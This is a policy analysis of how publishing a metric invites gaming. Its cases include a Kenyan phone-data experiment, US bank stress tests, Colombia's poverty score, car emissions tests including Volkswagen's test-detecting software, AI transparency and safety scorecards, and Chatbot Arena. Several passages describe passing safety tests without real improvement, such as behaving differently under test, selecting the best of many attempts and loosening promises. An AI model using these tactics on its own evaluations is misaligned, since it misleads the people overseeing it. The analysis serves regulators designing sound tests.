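So a public metric with "a 9.3% loss" could still be very informative or could have become useless. The experiment's average mixes the two situations, since some targets, such as how many texts a participant sent in the first week, should be much easier to predict from phone data than income is. Nobody knows how much of the variation in AI developers' safety any current indicator explains, so a regulator can't tell which row applies.

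The stakes were also small. Participants earned about $4 a week on average under the disclosed rules, roughly the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, and never more than $10 from a challenge. The incentive to game a metric depends on the size of the prize relative to the cost of gaming, and a developer may gain far more from each point than it would spend to fake it. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to payment, but the experiment tested this only over small sums. The pattern may not hold when a prize is large enough to justify hiring a team of engineers.

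Each challenge lasted less than a week, which was long enough to send more texts but hardly long enough to write software that sends them or to learn other people's tricks. The swindler with 30 SIM cards needed months. An AI developer might have a year between assessments and could copy whatever worked for its rivals, so the losses in Nairobi probably understate the losses from making an AI metric public over time.

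There are also too few AI developers to use the same method. The analysis of single-behaviour payments used 7,966 person-weeks of data. A regulator observing ten developers once a year would need about 800 years to collect as many observations. The method also requires a sample of people whose true traits are known, and no equivalent sample exists of AI developers whose true safety is known.

However, a regulator could measure gaming costs without experimenting on developers. It could take an openly available AI model and pay several independent teams to raise its score on a published list of harmful requests as cheaply as possible. Testing each team's version on unpublished requests would show whether it had become safer. If two teams each gained ten points without improving safety, one for $20,000 and the other for $100,000, gaming would cost between $2,000 and $10,000 a point. The regulator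 would need several teams because the adjustment depends heavily on how much costs vary.

Some costs are even easier to find. Björkegren and colleagues suggest using market prices, and a regulator could ask law firms what they charge to write a safety policy. It could also ask experts to guess. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. Their answers implied that calls were 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, while the experiment found they were about 14 times as hard. Even so, in the researchers' model, a disclosed formula for predicting income achieved about four fifths of the accuracy gain with these guesses that it did with the experimental estimates, although the guesses did not improve predictions of intelligence.

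Outside teams' estimates of how hard gaming is would need regular updating, because better AI tools may make it easier. The estimates would probably also be too high, since a developer's own staff know more about its models and records than outsiders do.

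## Observation: published tests in banking, welfare and car emissions

Participants in Nairobi could earn at most $10 from a challenge. Banks, local politicians and carmakers have faced known tests with far more at stake, but those cases had no control group to isolate the effect of disclosure.

### How the US bank stress test sets capital

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tests every year whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that the first test in 2009 covered 19 institutions and required 10 of them to raise $75 billion in total. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, is now a Fed governor and the main critic of the Fed's decision to publish its models.

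Federal Reserve officials write a scenario, then run each bank's data through the Fed's own models to project its losses and income. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by 30%. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks tested would lose almost $708 billion, and that their capital would fall from 12.8% of risk-weighted assets to 11.2%. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and risk-weighted assets are a total in which riskier assets count for more.

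Since 2020, the result has also determined how much capital each bank must hold. The formula for this "stress capital buffer" appears in the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025):

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year of planned dividends.

All three terms are percentages of risk-weighted assets. The buffer can't be lower than 2.5%, and it comes on top of a 4.5% minimum.

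Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, its capital ratio is projected to fall from 12% to 9%, and it plans dividends worth 0.5% of those assets. Its buffer is 3.5%, or $17.5 billion. If it can remove $2 billion from its projected losses, the buffer falls to 3.1% and the bank has $2 billion more to lend or pay out. Each dollar removed lowers required capital by a dollar until the buffer reaches 2.5%. A bank already at 2.5% can't reduce its buffer further by gaming the test.

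### Partial secrecy and the hedges of the 2010s

Before 2025, the Fed published a good deal about the test, but not enough for a bank to calculate its own result. It released each scenario by February 15 and described its models in general terms every year. From 2019 it also disclosed some of each model's structure and listed the most important variables. Barr argues that full disclosure would be like handing out exam questions in advance, because the test is meant to show how banks cope with conditions they could not fully foresee.

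The Fed also measured banks' loans as they stood on December 31, before it released the scenario, so banks could not rearrange their loans in response. This is close to a public rule with a secret draw, except that officials chose the scenario instead of drawing it at random and kept part of the rule secret.

Some banks gamed the test anyway. Barr describes "macro hedges" from the late 2010s, contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little protection, because they were short-term and would have become prohibitively expensive to renew as the economy turned down.

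Barr tells this story to argue against disclosure, and he gives no bank's name and no figures for what the hedges cost. But he was the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2022 and was well placed to know. The story only partly supports his case, because banks didn't need the secret coefficients to buy these hedges. Anyone could guess that the next scenario would be a deep recession. Secrecy didn't stop the practice either. By his account, supervisors stopped it by looking at what the banks were doing.

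### The lawsuit and the new rule

In December 2024, banking trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for public comment. Earlier that month, the Fed had promised to do much of this. Risk.net's *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reports that the two sides agreed in a court filing the following May to pause the case. Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, says the Fed made its promise in order to avoid litigation. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, thinks the Fed should have acted years earlier.

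*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a staff memo on the October 2025 proposal, explains that the Fed would publish each model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its known limitations and the alternatives considered. The Fed would also have to invite comments before making any material change. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarises the proposed threshold for a material change as at least 0.2 percentage points in any bank's projected capital ratio, or 0.1 points in the average. For the bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, 0.2 points is $1 billion.

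On September 30, 2026, the Fed's board adopted the changes by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr voted against them. The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, 鲍 reported in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Publishing the equations doesn't make the test fully public. Under the October proposal, the Fed would measure banks' balance sheets on September 30 and publish the draft scenario around October 15. If the final rule, which also changes the calendar, keeps that order, banks will know the models in advance but learn the scenario too late to rearrange their loans for it. How much that protects the test depends on how predictable the scenario is. Aiken and colleagues describe new published guides for seven of its 28 variables, adding to the existing ones for unemployment and house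 prices. Barr expects these limits on the scenario to make gaming easier.

Another change makes the test harder to game. Banks with large trading operations will now face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı* (2026) reports. Suppose the two shocks would cost a bank $10 billion and $9 billion. A hedge that pays $4 billion in the first shock and nothing in the second reduces the counted loss by only $1 billion. To reduce it further, the bank has to protect itself against both shocks, which comes closer to making it safer.

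The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. This should roughly halve the swings in capital requirements that banks complained about. It won't do much about gaming, because a trick that works in one year will lower the buffer by half as much for two years.

### Barr's predictions and the case for disclosure

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. For example, two kinds of loan might each lose 8% in a recession, while the Fed's model projects 8% for one and 5% for the other. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first to the second cuts its projected losses by $300 million without becoming safer. Banks wouldn't know which loans to pick if the model were secret, but any bank can look them up once the coefficients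 are public. Barr therefore worries that banks will crowd into the same assets, creating a risk to the whole system that wouldn't appear in any individual bank's results.

He also expects a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk models because the Fed's are the ones that count. Every bank would then share any error in the Fed's models. Aiken and colleagues, the staff who wrote the proposal, partly agree. They list a possible monoculture among the drawbacks of disclosure, along with delays in updating models while risks build up in areas where the test is lenient.

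Those delays are Barr's other main concern. He points to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies the government took over in 2008, whose supervisory stress test had become formulaic. He cites *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* by Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), which found that the regulator never updated the mortgage model while the rule was in force, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. This is good evidence that a rule fixed in regulation can become outdated, but not evidence of gaming, since an outdated model would have missed the losses even if neither company had tried to exploit it.

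Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, argues that stagnation has already begun, because the Fed froze banks' buffers at their existing levels until 2027 while it considered comments. Bowman defended the freeze in the Federal Reserve (2026) announcement, saying that waiting would let the Fed correct its models first. A single pause during the change of system seems weak evidence for either view. If the Fed spotted a new risk in 2028 and took two years to add it to the test, that would be stronger evidence of stagnation.

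Bowman argues that disclosure serves due process and improves the models. Banks have to plan around a requirement worth billions, and until now they could not check the calculation or challenge its assumptions. Publishing the models lets academics, analysts and banks find mistakes. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Waller (2025) makes the same argument about feedback and fairness, and expects the test to stay sensitive to risk. In these statements, neither Bowman nor Waller responds to the prediction that banks will game the test.

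The feedback may be one-sided. Barr expects banks to object where a model overstates their losses but not where it understates them, so that each round of comments loosens the test a little more. Academics and campaigners can push the other way, but they know less about the banks' loans and have much less money at stake. A regulator that publishes its AI safety metric for comment should expect the same imbalance, and could reduce it by paying outsiders to find where the metric is too lenient.

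The two sides also disagree about whether predictability is good, though both could easily be right. Banks currently hold more capital than required, partly in case the next test goes badly. The staff memo counts fewer surprises as a benefit because banks can plan better. Barr thinks banks will respond by holding less of this extra capital, which would leave them weaker in a real recession.

### The $115 billion figure

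Along with publishing its models, the Fed proposed changing several of them. Barr says that if the Fed had used the new credit, market and operational risk models in 2024 or 2025, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, which comes to roughly $115 billion. The calculation applies both sets of models to the same balance sheets, so it measures the effect of changing the models and excludes any gaming by banks in response to disclosure. The Fed could have softened its models without publishing them, or published the stricter ones.

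The proposal's defenders expected changes to another model, which projects banks' revenue, to largely cancel this out. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new revenue model relies partly on banks' own estimates of some of their income and expenses, and banks will have a reason to be optimistic. Optimistic estimates would be altered input, the kind of gaming that depends on self-reporting. Barr also notes that the proposal acknowledged that gaming in general would increase but did not estimate by how much.

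### A model of secrecy in stress tests

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) sets out what a regulator gains and loses by hiding its model. Disclosing the model leads banks to game the test, as Barr says, but hiding it can make them avoid socially valuable investments for fear of failing.

To see how, suppose a bank is considering a new type of loan. It would earn $10 million if the regulator's model treats the loans mildly and lose $30 million if the model treats them harshly. If the model is secret and the bank thinks there is a 60% chance of mild treatment, the loans are worth

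0.6 × $10 million − 0.4 × $30 million = −$6 million,

so it makes none of them, including the ones it knows to be sound. If the model is public, the bank makes every loan that the model treats mildly, including the ones it knows to be bad.

The regulator can also encourage sound lending by keeping its model secret and making the test easier. So even if the banks show that secrecy discourages lending, that alone doesn't justify disclosure. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can still be best, for instance when a bank running short of capital wouldn't do too much harm. For AI, the equivalent of that shortfall would be an unsafe model passing the test. If that could be a disaster, their result gives a regulator more reason to keep part of the test hidden.

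Barr would rather lower the stakes of the stress test by setting capital buffers through ordinary regulation and using the test only to inform supervisors, who could then change the scenarios and models freely. This would remove the legal argument for publishing the models and most of the reason to game them. However, capital requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely, and banks would still care about the published results because investors read them.

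### What the banking record can show so far

There are no results yet from a stress test under full disclosure, so claims that disclosure has improved or ruined the test are forecasts. The 2026 test largely used the previous year's models, and the Federal Reserve (2026) stated that the results would not affect capital requirements. The 2027 test will be the first to use models revised after public comment.

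Researchers could detect some kinds of gaming once there is data. The largest banks must also run the scenario through their own models. If they start favouring assets that the Fed's models underrate, their own projected losses should rise relative to the Fed's. But this check works only while banks maintain independent models, so it would miss the gaming Barr fears if the monoculture he also fears developed. A simpler check, for window dressing, is to compare each bank's balance sheet on September 30 with those a few weeks earlier and later to see whether its portfolio became safer just for that day.

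Showing that disclosure caused any change will be harder, because every bank gets the equations at once, in the same year that the models, calendar and market shocks change. Banks whose buffers are stuck at 2.5% could serve as a rough comparison group, since they gain little from gaming the test. But they also tend to be smaller and trade less, so the comparison would be suggestive at best.

### Colombia's poverty score

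Colombia allows a clearer before-and-after comparison. In the 1990s it began scoring households from 0 (poorest) to 100, using a survey called Sisbén that covered topics such as housing, schooling and income. Urban households on the poorer side of a cutoff at 47 qualified for benefits including subsidised health insurance. Local governments conducted the interviews, at first without having the formula that turned answers into scores.

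In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) examined the distribution of urban scores in each year from 1994 to 2003. In the early years the distribution was smooth around the cutoff of 47. After local officials received the formula in about 1997, it dropped sharply at the cutoff, with too many households just below and too few just above. They estimated that the manipulation cost around 7% of the national health and social security budget.

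Invented numbers can illustrate the method. If roughly 100,000 people should have each score between 44 and 50, but 130,000 score 46 and only 70,000 score 48, then somebody has probably moved about 30,000 people across the cutoff. The strategic classification model predicts this bunching.

Gaming the score took almost no effort, because an official or interviewer who knew the formula could see which answer to change, and by how much, to bring a household under 47. The cliff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Even before they had the formula, some politicians used a cruder method, scheduling more interviews in the run-up to elections.

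Camacho and Conover have strong evidence that the formula made precise manipulation possible. A cliff appeared at exactly 47 just after officials learned how to calculate the score, which is hard to explain otherwise. The size of the effect is less certain, because there was no comparison group of towns without the formula and the value of qualifying may have been changing at the same time. The method also misses some cheating. If an official moved households from 60 to 30, their scores would fall in the middle of the distribution and leave no cliff.

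This could happen without the government releasing the formula publicly, because the people filling in the forms had it. AI developers that report their own incidents are in the same position as those Colombian town halls.

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and formula in 2003, but this stops manipulation only until officials work out the new formula. The current version, Sisbén IV, also checks households' answers against other government records. This is a better fix because it makes a false answer riskier for anyone who knows the formula.

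A regulator with nine AI developers has too few scores to look for a sudden drop at a threshold, but it might find one in the developers' internal records. Suppose developers must report every incident they rate 7 or higher out of 10. If a company's files contain 400 incidents rated 6 and only 30 rated 7, an inspector would have good reason to check whether some of the 6s should have been rated higher.

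### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The European test for cars' carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions was a fully public metric. Until 2017, every new model ran the same 20-minute sequence of speeds on laboratory rollers, and carmakers knew each acceleration in advance. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. The 2018 update of its *From Laboratory to Road* found that cars from 2001 emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory, and cars from 2017 about 39% more.

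Applying those percentages to the average official figures for new cars in the European Union shows how much of the apparent progress was real.

| | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official emissions (grams of CO₂ per km) | 170 | 119 | −30% |
| Excess on the road | 8% | 39% | |
| Implied emissions on the road | 184 | 165 | −10% |

About a third of the reduction also occurred outside the laboratory, so the metric had lost most but not all of its value as a measure of progress.

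The test had been public all along, so disclosure can't explain why the gap grew, but the stakes had changed. Under a 2009 law, carmakers faced fines of up to €95 per car for each gram by which their fleet exceeded its target, and several countries tied car taxes to the official figure. For a company selling a million cars a year, one gram could mean a fine of up to €95 million. The company could lower its test result by pumping up the test car's tyres, taping over the gaps around its doors or choosing the lightest version of a model, and much of this was legal.

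Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used Dutch drivers' fuel records and found that the gap between official and on-road fuel consumption grew sharply as CO₂ figures came to matter more. This fits Frankel and Kartik's prediction that higher stakes make a score less informative. The timing supports the claim that regulation caused most of the growth, but the exact share can't be determined from timing alone because drivers' habits and the equipment in their cars also changed. Reynaert and Sallee also estimate that car buyers gained from the gaming on balance, because it was cheaper than real improvements and kept prices down. The people affected by the extra emissions bore the loss.

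Volkswagen's fraud concerned another pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and was far more serious than taping doors. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test and turned them down on the road. Once engineers had written the code, installing it in another car cost almost nothing, whereas controls that worked all the time would have required more expensive hardware or worsened performance.

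Repeating the laboratory test could never have revealed this. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT on a grant of about $50,000, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and was not satisfied. In September 2015, with approval for its next diesel models at risk, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The software was in about 11 million cars. Fines, settlements and buybacks have cost the company more than €30 billion.

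The Volkswagen case is the strongest evidence of cause in the three fields. The same car behaved differently in the test and on the road, investigators found the code responsible, and the company confessed. The case doesn't show how common such software was elsewhere, but high emissions on the road were not confined to Volkswagen. In 2014 the ICCT reported that 15 modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides in real driving.

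In 2017, the European Union added a road test that measures emissions with portable equipment. The rules for a valid trip are public, including its length, its mix of town and motorway driving and the range of temperatures allowed. The exact route, traffic and weather vary between trips, so a carmaker can't program a car for one known sequence. At first, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and the EU later tightened this to 1.43 times. Diesels approved under the road test emit far less nitrogen oxide in use than earlier ones, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the test, because a stricter limit, new technology and fear of prosecution came at around the same time. A car can still pollute more in colder weather or under harder driving than the test allows.

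The road test sets no limit for CO₂, so the EU instead replaced the old laboratory sequence with a longer and more realistic one, which carmakers again knew second by second. The ICCT found that the gap between official and real-world CO₂ emissions in Germany was only about 8% for cars from 2018, but had grown to 14% for cars from 2022.

The EU also requires new cars to carry meters that record the fuel they use. In 2024, the European Commission used these records to report that plug-in hybrids were emitting about 3.5 times their official figure. Carmakers hadn't needed to fake anything to get the lower figure, because the official formula assumed that owners would drive on battery power much more often than they did. The EU has since changed that assumption.

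An AI regulator could look for the same gap by comparing a model's results on the official test with a random sample of its behaviour in ordinary use, with users' details removed. If the model refuses 98% of harmful requests in the test but only 70% of similar requests from real users, the regulator can tell that the test result is a poor guide to ordinary use without knowing how the developer achieved it. The sample would have to come from someone other than the developer, or from records that an auditor can inspect, because a developer that cheats on the test, as Volkswagen did, could also supply a misleading sample.

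## Observation: AI developers under public scorecards

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have publicly graded AI developers and told them the grading criteria. A low grade brings bad publicity but no fine, so developers face much weaker pressure than banks and carmakers do. However, these scorecards cover the companies that an AI regulator would have to judge.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

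A foundation model is a large AI model that many products can be built on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on how much they revealed about their main model. It used 100 indicators worth one point each, such as whether the developer discloses what it pays the people who prepare its training data. The average score was 37.

The researchers published the standard for awarding each point and reused the same indicators in May 2024, so by then the index was close to a fully public metric. In that round, 14 developers averaged 58. In December 2025, after the researchers had revised most of the indicators, 13 developers averaged 40.7.

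The index measures disclosure, so a developer that raises its score by publishing more has become more transparent, unless what it publishes is false or contains almost no information. But a transparent developer can still have an unsafe model.

Six developers appear in all three editions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
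| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked each developer to write a report covering all 100 indicators. For the first edition, the researchers had searched for public information themselves. The average score rose by 21 points. New disclosures on an average of 16.6 indicators per developer added 14.2 points, about two thirds of the rise. New companies explain little of the rest, because the eight returning developers gained 19 points on average. Some of it probably came from developers pointing to information that the researchers had missed.

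AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI make the cleanest comparison because the researchers scored them on the same models in both years. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta 6 and OpenAI 1. A company could therefore double or triple its score without changing its model, but knowing the criteria didn't lead every company to do so.

The index caused much of the new disclosure, and this is unusually clear because the information first appeared in reports that companies wrote for it. Bommasani and colleagues also point to an earlier audit, which found that face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those gaps had shrunk considerably, but Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had left out, still had gaps about as large as the original ones. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because the companies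 left out show roughly what might have happened without the audit.

Some of the points companies earned in 2024 gave the public little information. Scores on the treatment of data workers rose from 17% to 50%, partly because several companies earned points by stating that they used no outside workers. Without those companies, the figure was 36%.

### Why the average fell in 2025

Most of the 17-point fall in the average score in the third edition came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Still, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the edition, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) both say that transparency declined.

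| What changed between 2024 and 2025 | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Five developers left, with an average 2024 score of 63 | −2.6 |
| The nine that remained went from 55 to 49 | −6.1 |
| Four developers joined, with an average score of 22 | −8.5 |
| Total | −17.2 |

The newcomers were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Adding them gives a fuller picture of the industry but doesn't mean any company became less transparent.

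The 6.1-point fall among the nine remaining companies has several possible causes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Another 55 were new, and the rest were modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Many were also stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

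The share of contacted companies that agreed to write their own reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers wrote reports for six companies that declined. Those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own. Part of this gap exists because secretive companies are less likely to write a report. The gap was much smaller on six indicators that outsiders can check without a report, such as whether the model's weights are public. On these, the six companies averaged 3.5 points and the seven averaged 4.6.

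A change in who wrote the reports can't explain the whole fall. Five of the six companies in the first table wrote their own reports in both years, and their average still dropped from 54 to 42. The remaining explanations are stricter indicators, different models and real withdrawal of information. Wan and colleagues document some withdrawals. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Mistral nominated a model with public weights in 2024 and one with private weights in 2025. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so nobody can say precisely how much of the fall each cause explains. It was still possible to score well on the new list, as Writer rose from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95, the highest score in any edition.

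IBM copied the format of the researchers' sample answers for almost every indicator. This mostly made the disclosures easier to compare, though it would be a bad sign in a test of judgement. IBM may also have had less to lose from disclosure. It put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most computing.

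A yes-or-no indicator also misses changes in how much detail a developer discloses. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 768 chips of one kind and 2,048 of another. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors" of three kinds, with a rough split between suppliers, and its score didn't fall.

The new rules also contain a loophole. A developer that lacks a figure because a supplier holds it earns the point by naming the supplier, and a developer can usually also earn the point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. A company could therefore sign a contract that keeps its energy use secret and still earn the point for disclosing it. Wan and colleagues don't report that any company has done this on purpose.

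Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into the scoring process. In 2025, companies could correct or add to their disclosures after seeing their provisional scores, and this raised the average by 9.7 points. That is more than the entire fall in scores among the nine returning companies.

Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, they behave like the first section's hypothetical developer, which stopped at 73 because the pass mark was 70, even though this index has no pass mark. The companies at the top sell mainly to other businesses, which have practical reasons to ask what is in a model before building on it.

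### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index grades companies on conduct as well as disclosure. The Future of Life Institute sorts the index's 37 indicators into six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven reviewers each graded companies in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The previous edition had included 35 of the indicators, so companies knew almost all of them in advance.

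| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 |

Only Meta's grade rose. Four fell, including OpenAI's, although the report's text elsewhere gives OpenAI a C+ for the same score of 2.28. If companies were trying to game this index, they had little success.

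One reason may be that the weights aren't fixed. Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within a domain, so a company knows the indicators but not how much each one will count. Reviewers can also discount gestures that take little effort. Four companies have no safety framework, which is a published policy on how a developer will identify and limit severe risks. They got a little credit in that domain for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Under a fixed formula, those signatures would have earned a set amount of credit regardless of what reviewers thought of them.

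Nobody outside the institute can recompute a grade. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a company's grade fell because of its conduct or because a reviewer changed their mind. The choice of reviewers therefore matters a great deal, and Axios notes that several are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safeguards they need.

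xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh shows how hard the grades are to interpret. Reviewers criticised its thin testing for dangerous capabilities and reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors. But xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, and returning the survey is itself one of the indicators. The change in grade doesn't reveal how much xAI lost for being unsafe and how much for being silent.

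Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and noted that more than half of them now take part. He is in a position to hear about such discussions, but he benefits if the index seems influential. Five companies have published fuller safety frameworks, but they did so as legal deadlines approached, so the change can't be attributed to the index alone.

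### Promises that are easy to keep

The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

If a company is scored on whether it keeps its own commitments, outsiders don't have to agree on a standard. But the company can then raise its score by making commitments that are easier to keep.

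Suppose a regulator scores developers on the share of promised repairs they complete, and each developer knows of 100 flaws in its model.

| What the developer does | Promises kept | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to fix 100 and fixes 80 | 80% | 80 |
| Promises to fix 100, changes the promise to 80, and fixes 80 | 100% | 80 |
| Promises to fix 20 and fixes 20 | 100% | 20 |

The most ambitious promise gets the lowest score. Developers can change a promise with almost no effort, so this metric has the same weakness as the share of incidents reported, discussed in the first section, in that the developer controls the denominator.

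A vague promise is even safer for a company than a modest one. The Future of Life Institute complains that safety frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds. If a company promises to stop when risks become "unacceptable", nobody can prove that it should have stopped. Conditions that depend on rivals can have the same effect. If five companies each promise to pause as soon as the other four do, all five can keep their promises without ever pausing.

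A company can have good reasons to revise a promise. It may learn that a threshold was badly chosen, or believe that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. An outsider can't easily distinguish these reasons from convenience, especially if the change comes just before the promise would have started to constrain the company.

A regulator could instead hold each company to the strictest version of its promise from the past few years. That would remove the benefit of last-minute rewriting, but it would also make companies reluctant to promise anything ambitious. A better method is to grade the content of the promise against an outside standard, deduct points for breaking or weakening the promise, and always give the lowest score to a company with no promise.

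The institute's reviewers do something like this. Anthropic got a B−, the highest grade for safety frameworks, despite its retreat, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework, got an F. News coverage can create the opposite incentive. The Axios headline was about companies retreating from their pledges, which can't apply to a company that never made one.

Public scoring can at least produce evidence about whether companies keep their promises. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier count of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 transparency index, which covers a somewhat different group, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some of them because they were asked to for the index. These descriptions don't show whether the protections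 work.

### Choosing which result to publish

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard that ranks models by how much people like their answers. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them. Arena doesn't measure safety, but it tries out a design that matters for safety metrics, in which users write new questions every day, so developers can't memorise the test in advance.

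*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million votes and found that a few AI companies could raise their leaderboard scores by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Picking the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operators they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error they report imply that luck typically moves a score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of several identical copies should then beat the average by these amounts.

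| Copies tested | Expected gain from luck |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score brings some real improvement. Suppose the versions' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, on top of the 10 points of luck. The highest scorer of 27 would then be about 45 points above average, with about 36 of those points from real quality and 9 from luck. Users would benefit from the 36 points if the company released the version it had tested.

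Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that the model ranked on Chatbot Arena was the same one the developer released. In April 2025, Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked 32nd. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and updated their rules.

Companies with more models on the Arena leaderboard also collect more of its questions and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a similar test, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without any. It improved little on other tasks. ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions, so this result doesn't directly measure how many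 more human votes a company would win.

The operators disputed the paper, replying that any developer could submit several versions, that those who submitted fewer weren't being treated unfairly, and that there was little point in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. They did agree to change how they choose which models users see. Singh and most of the other main contributors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed that Arena was showing its models too rarely. That is a reason to read their complaints about fairness with some care, but the effect of picking the best score follows from simple statistics.

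A public rule with a secret draw has the same weakness if developers can try repeatedly and hide their failures. A model with a 10% chance of passing a random safety test has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 94% chance in 27. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. For a safety test, publishing every score matters more, because an observer who knows that a model passed only once in 27 attempts will give that pass little weight.

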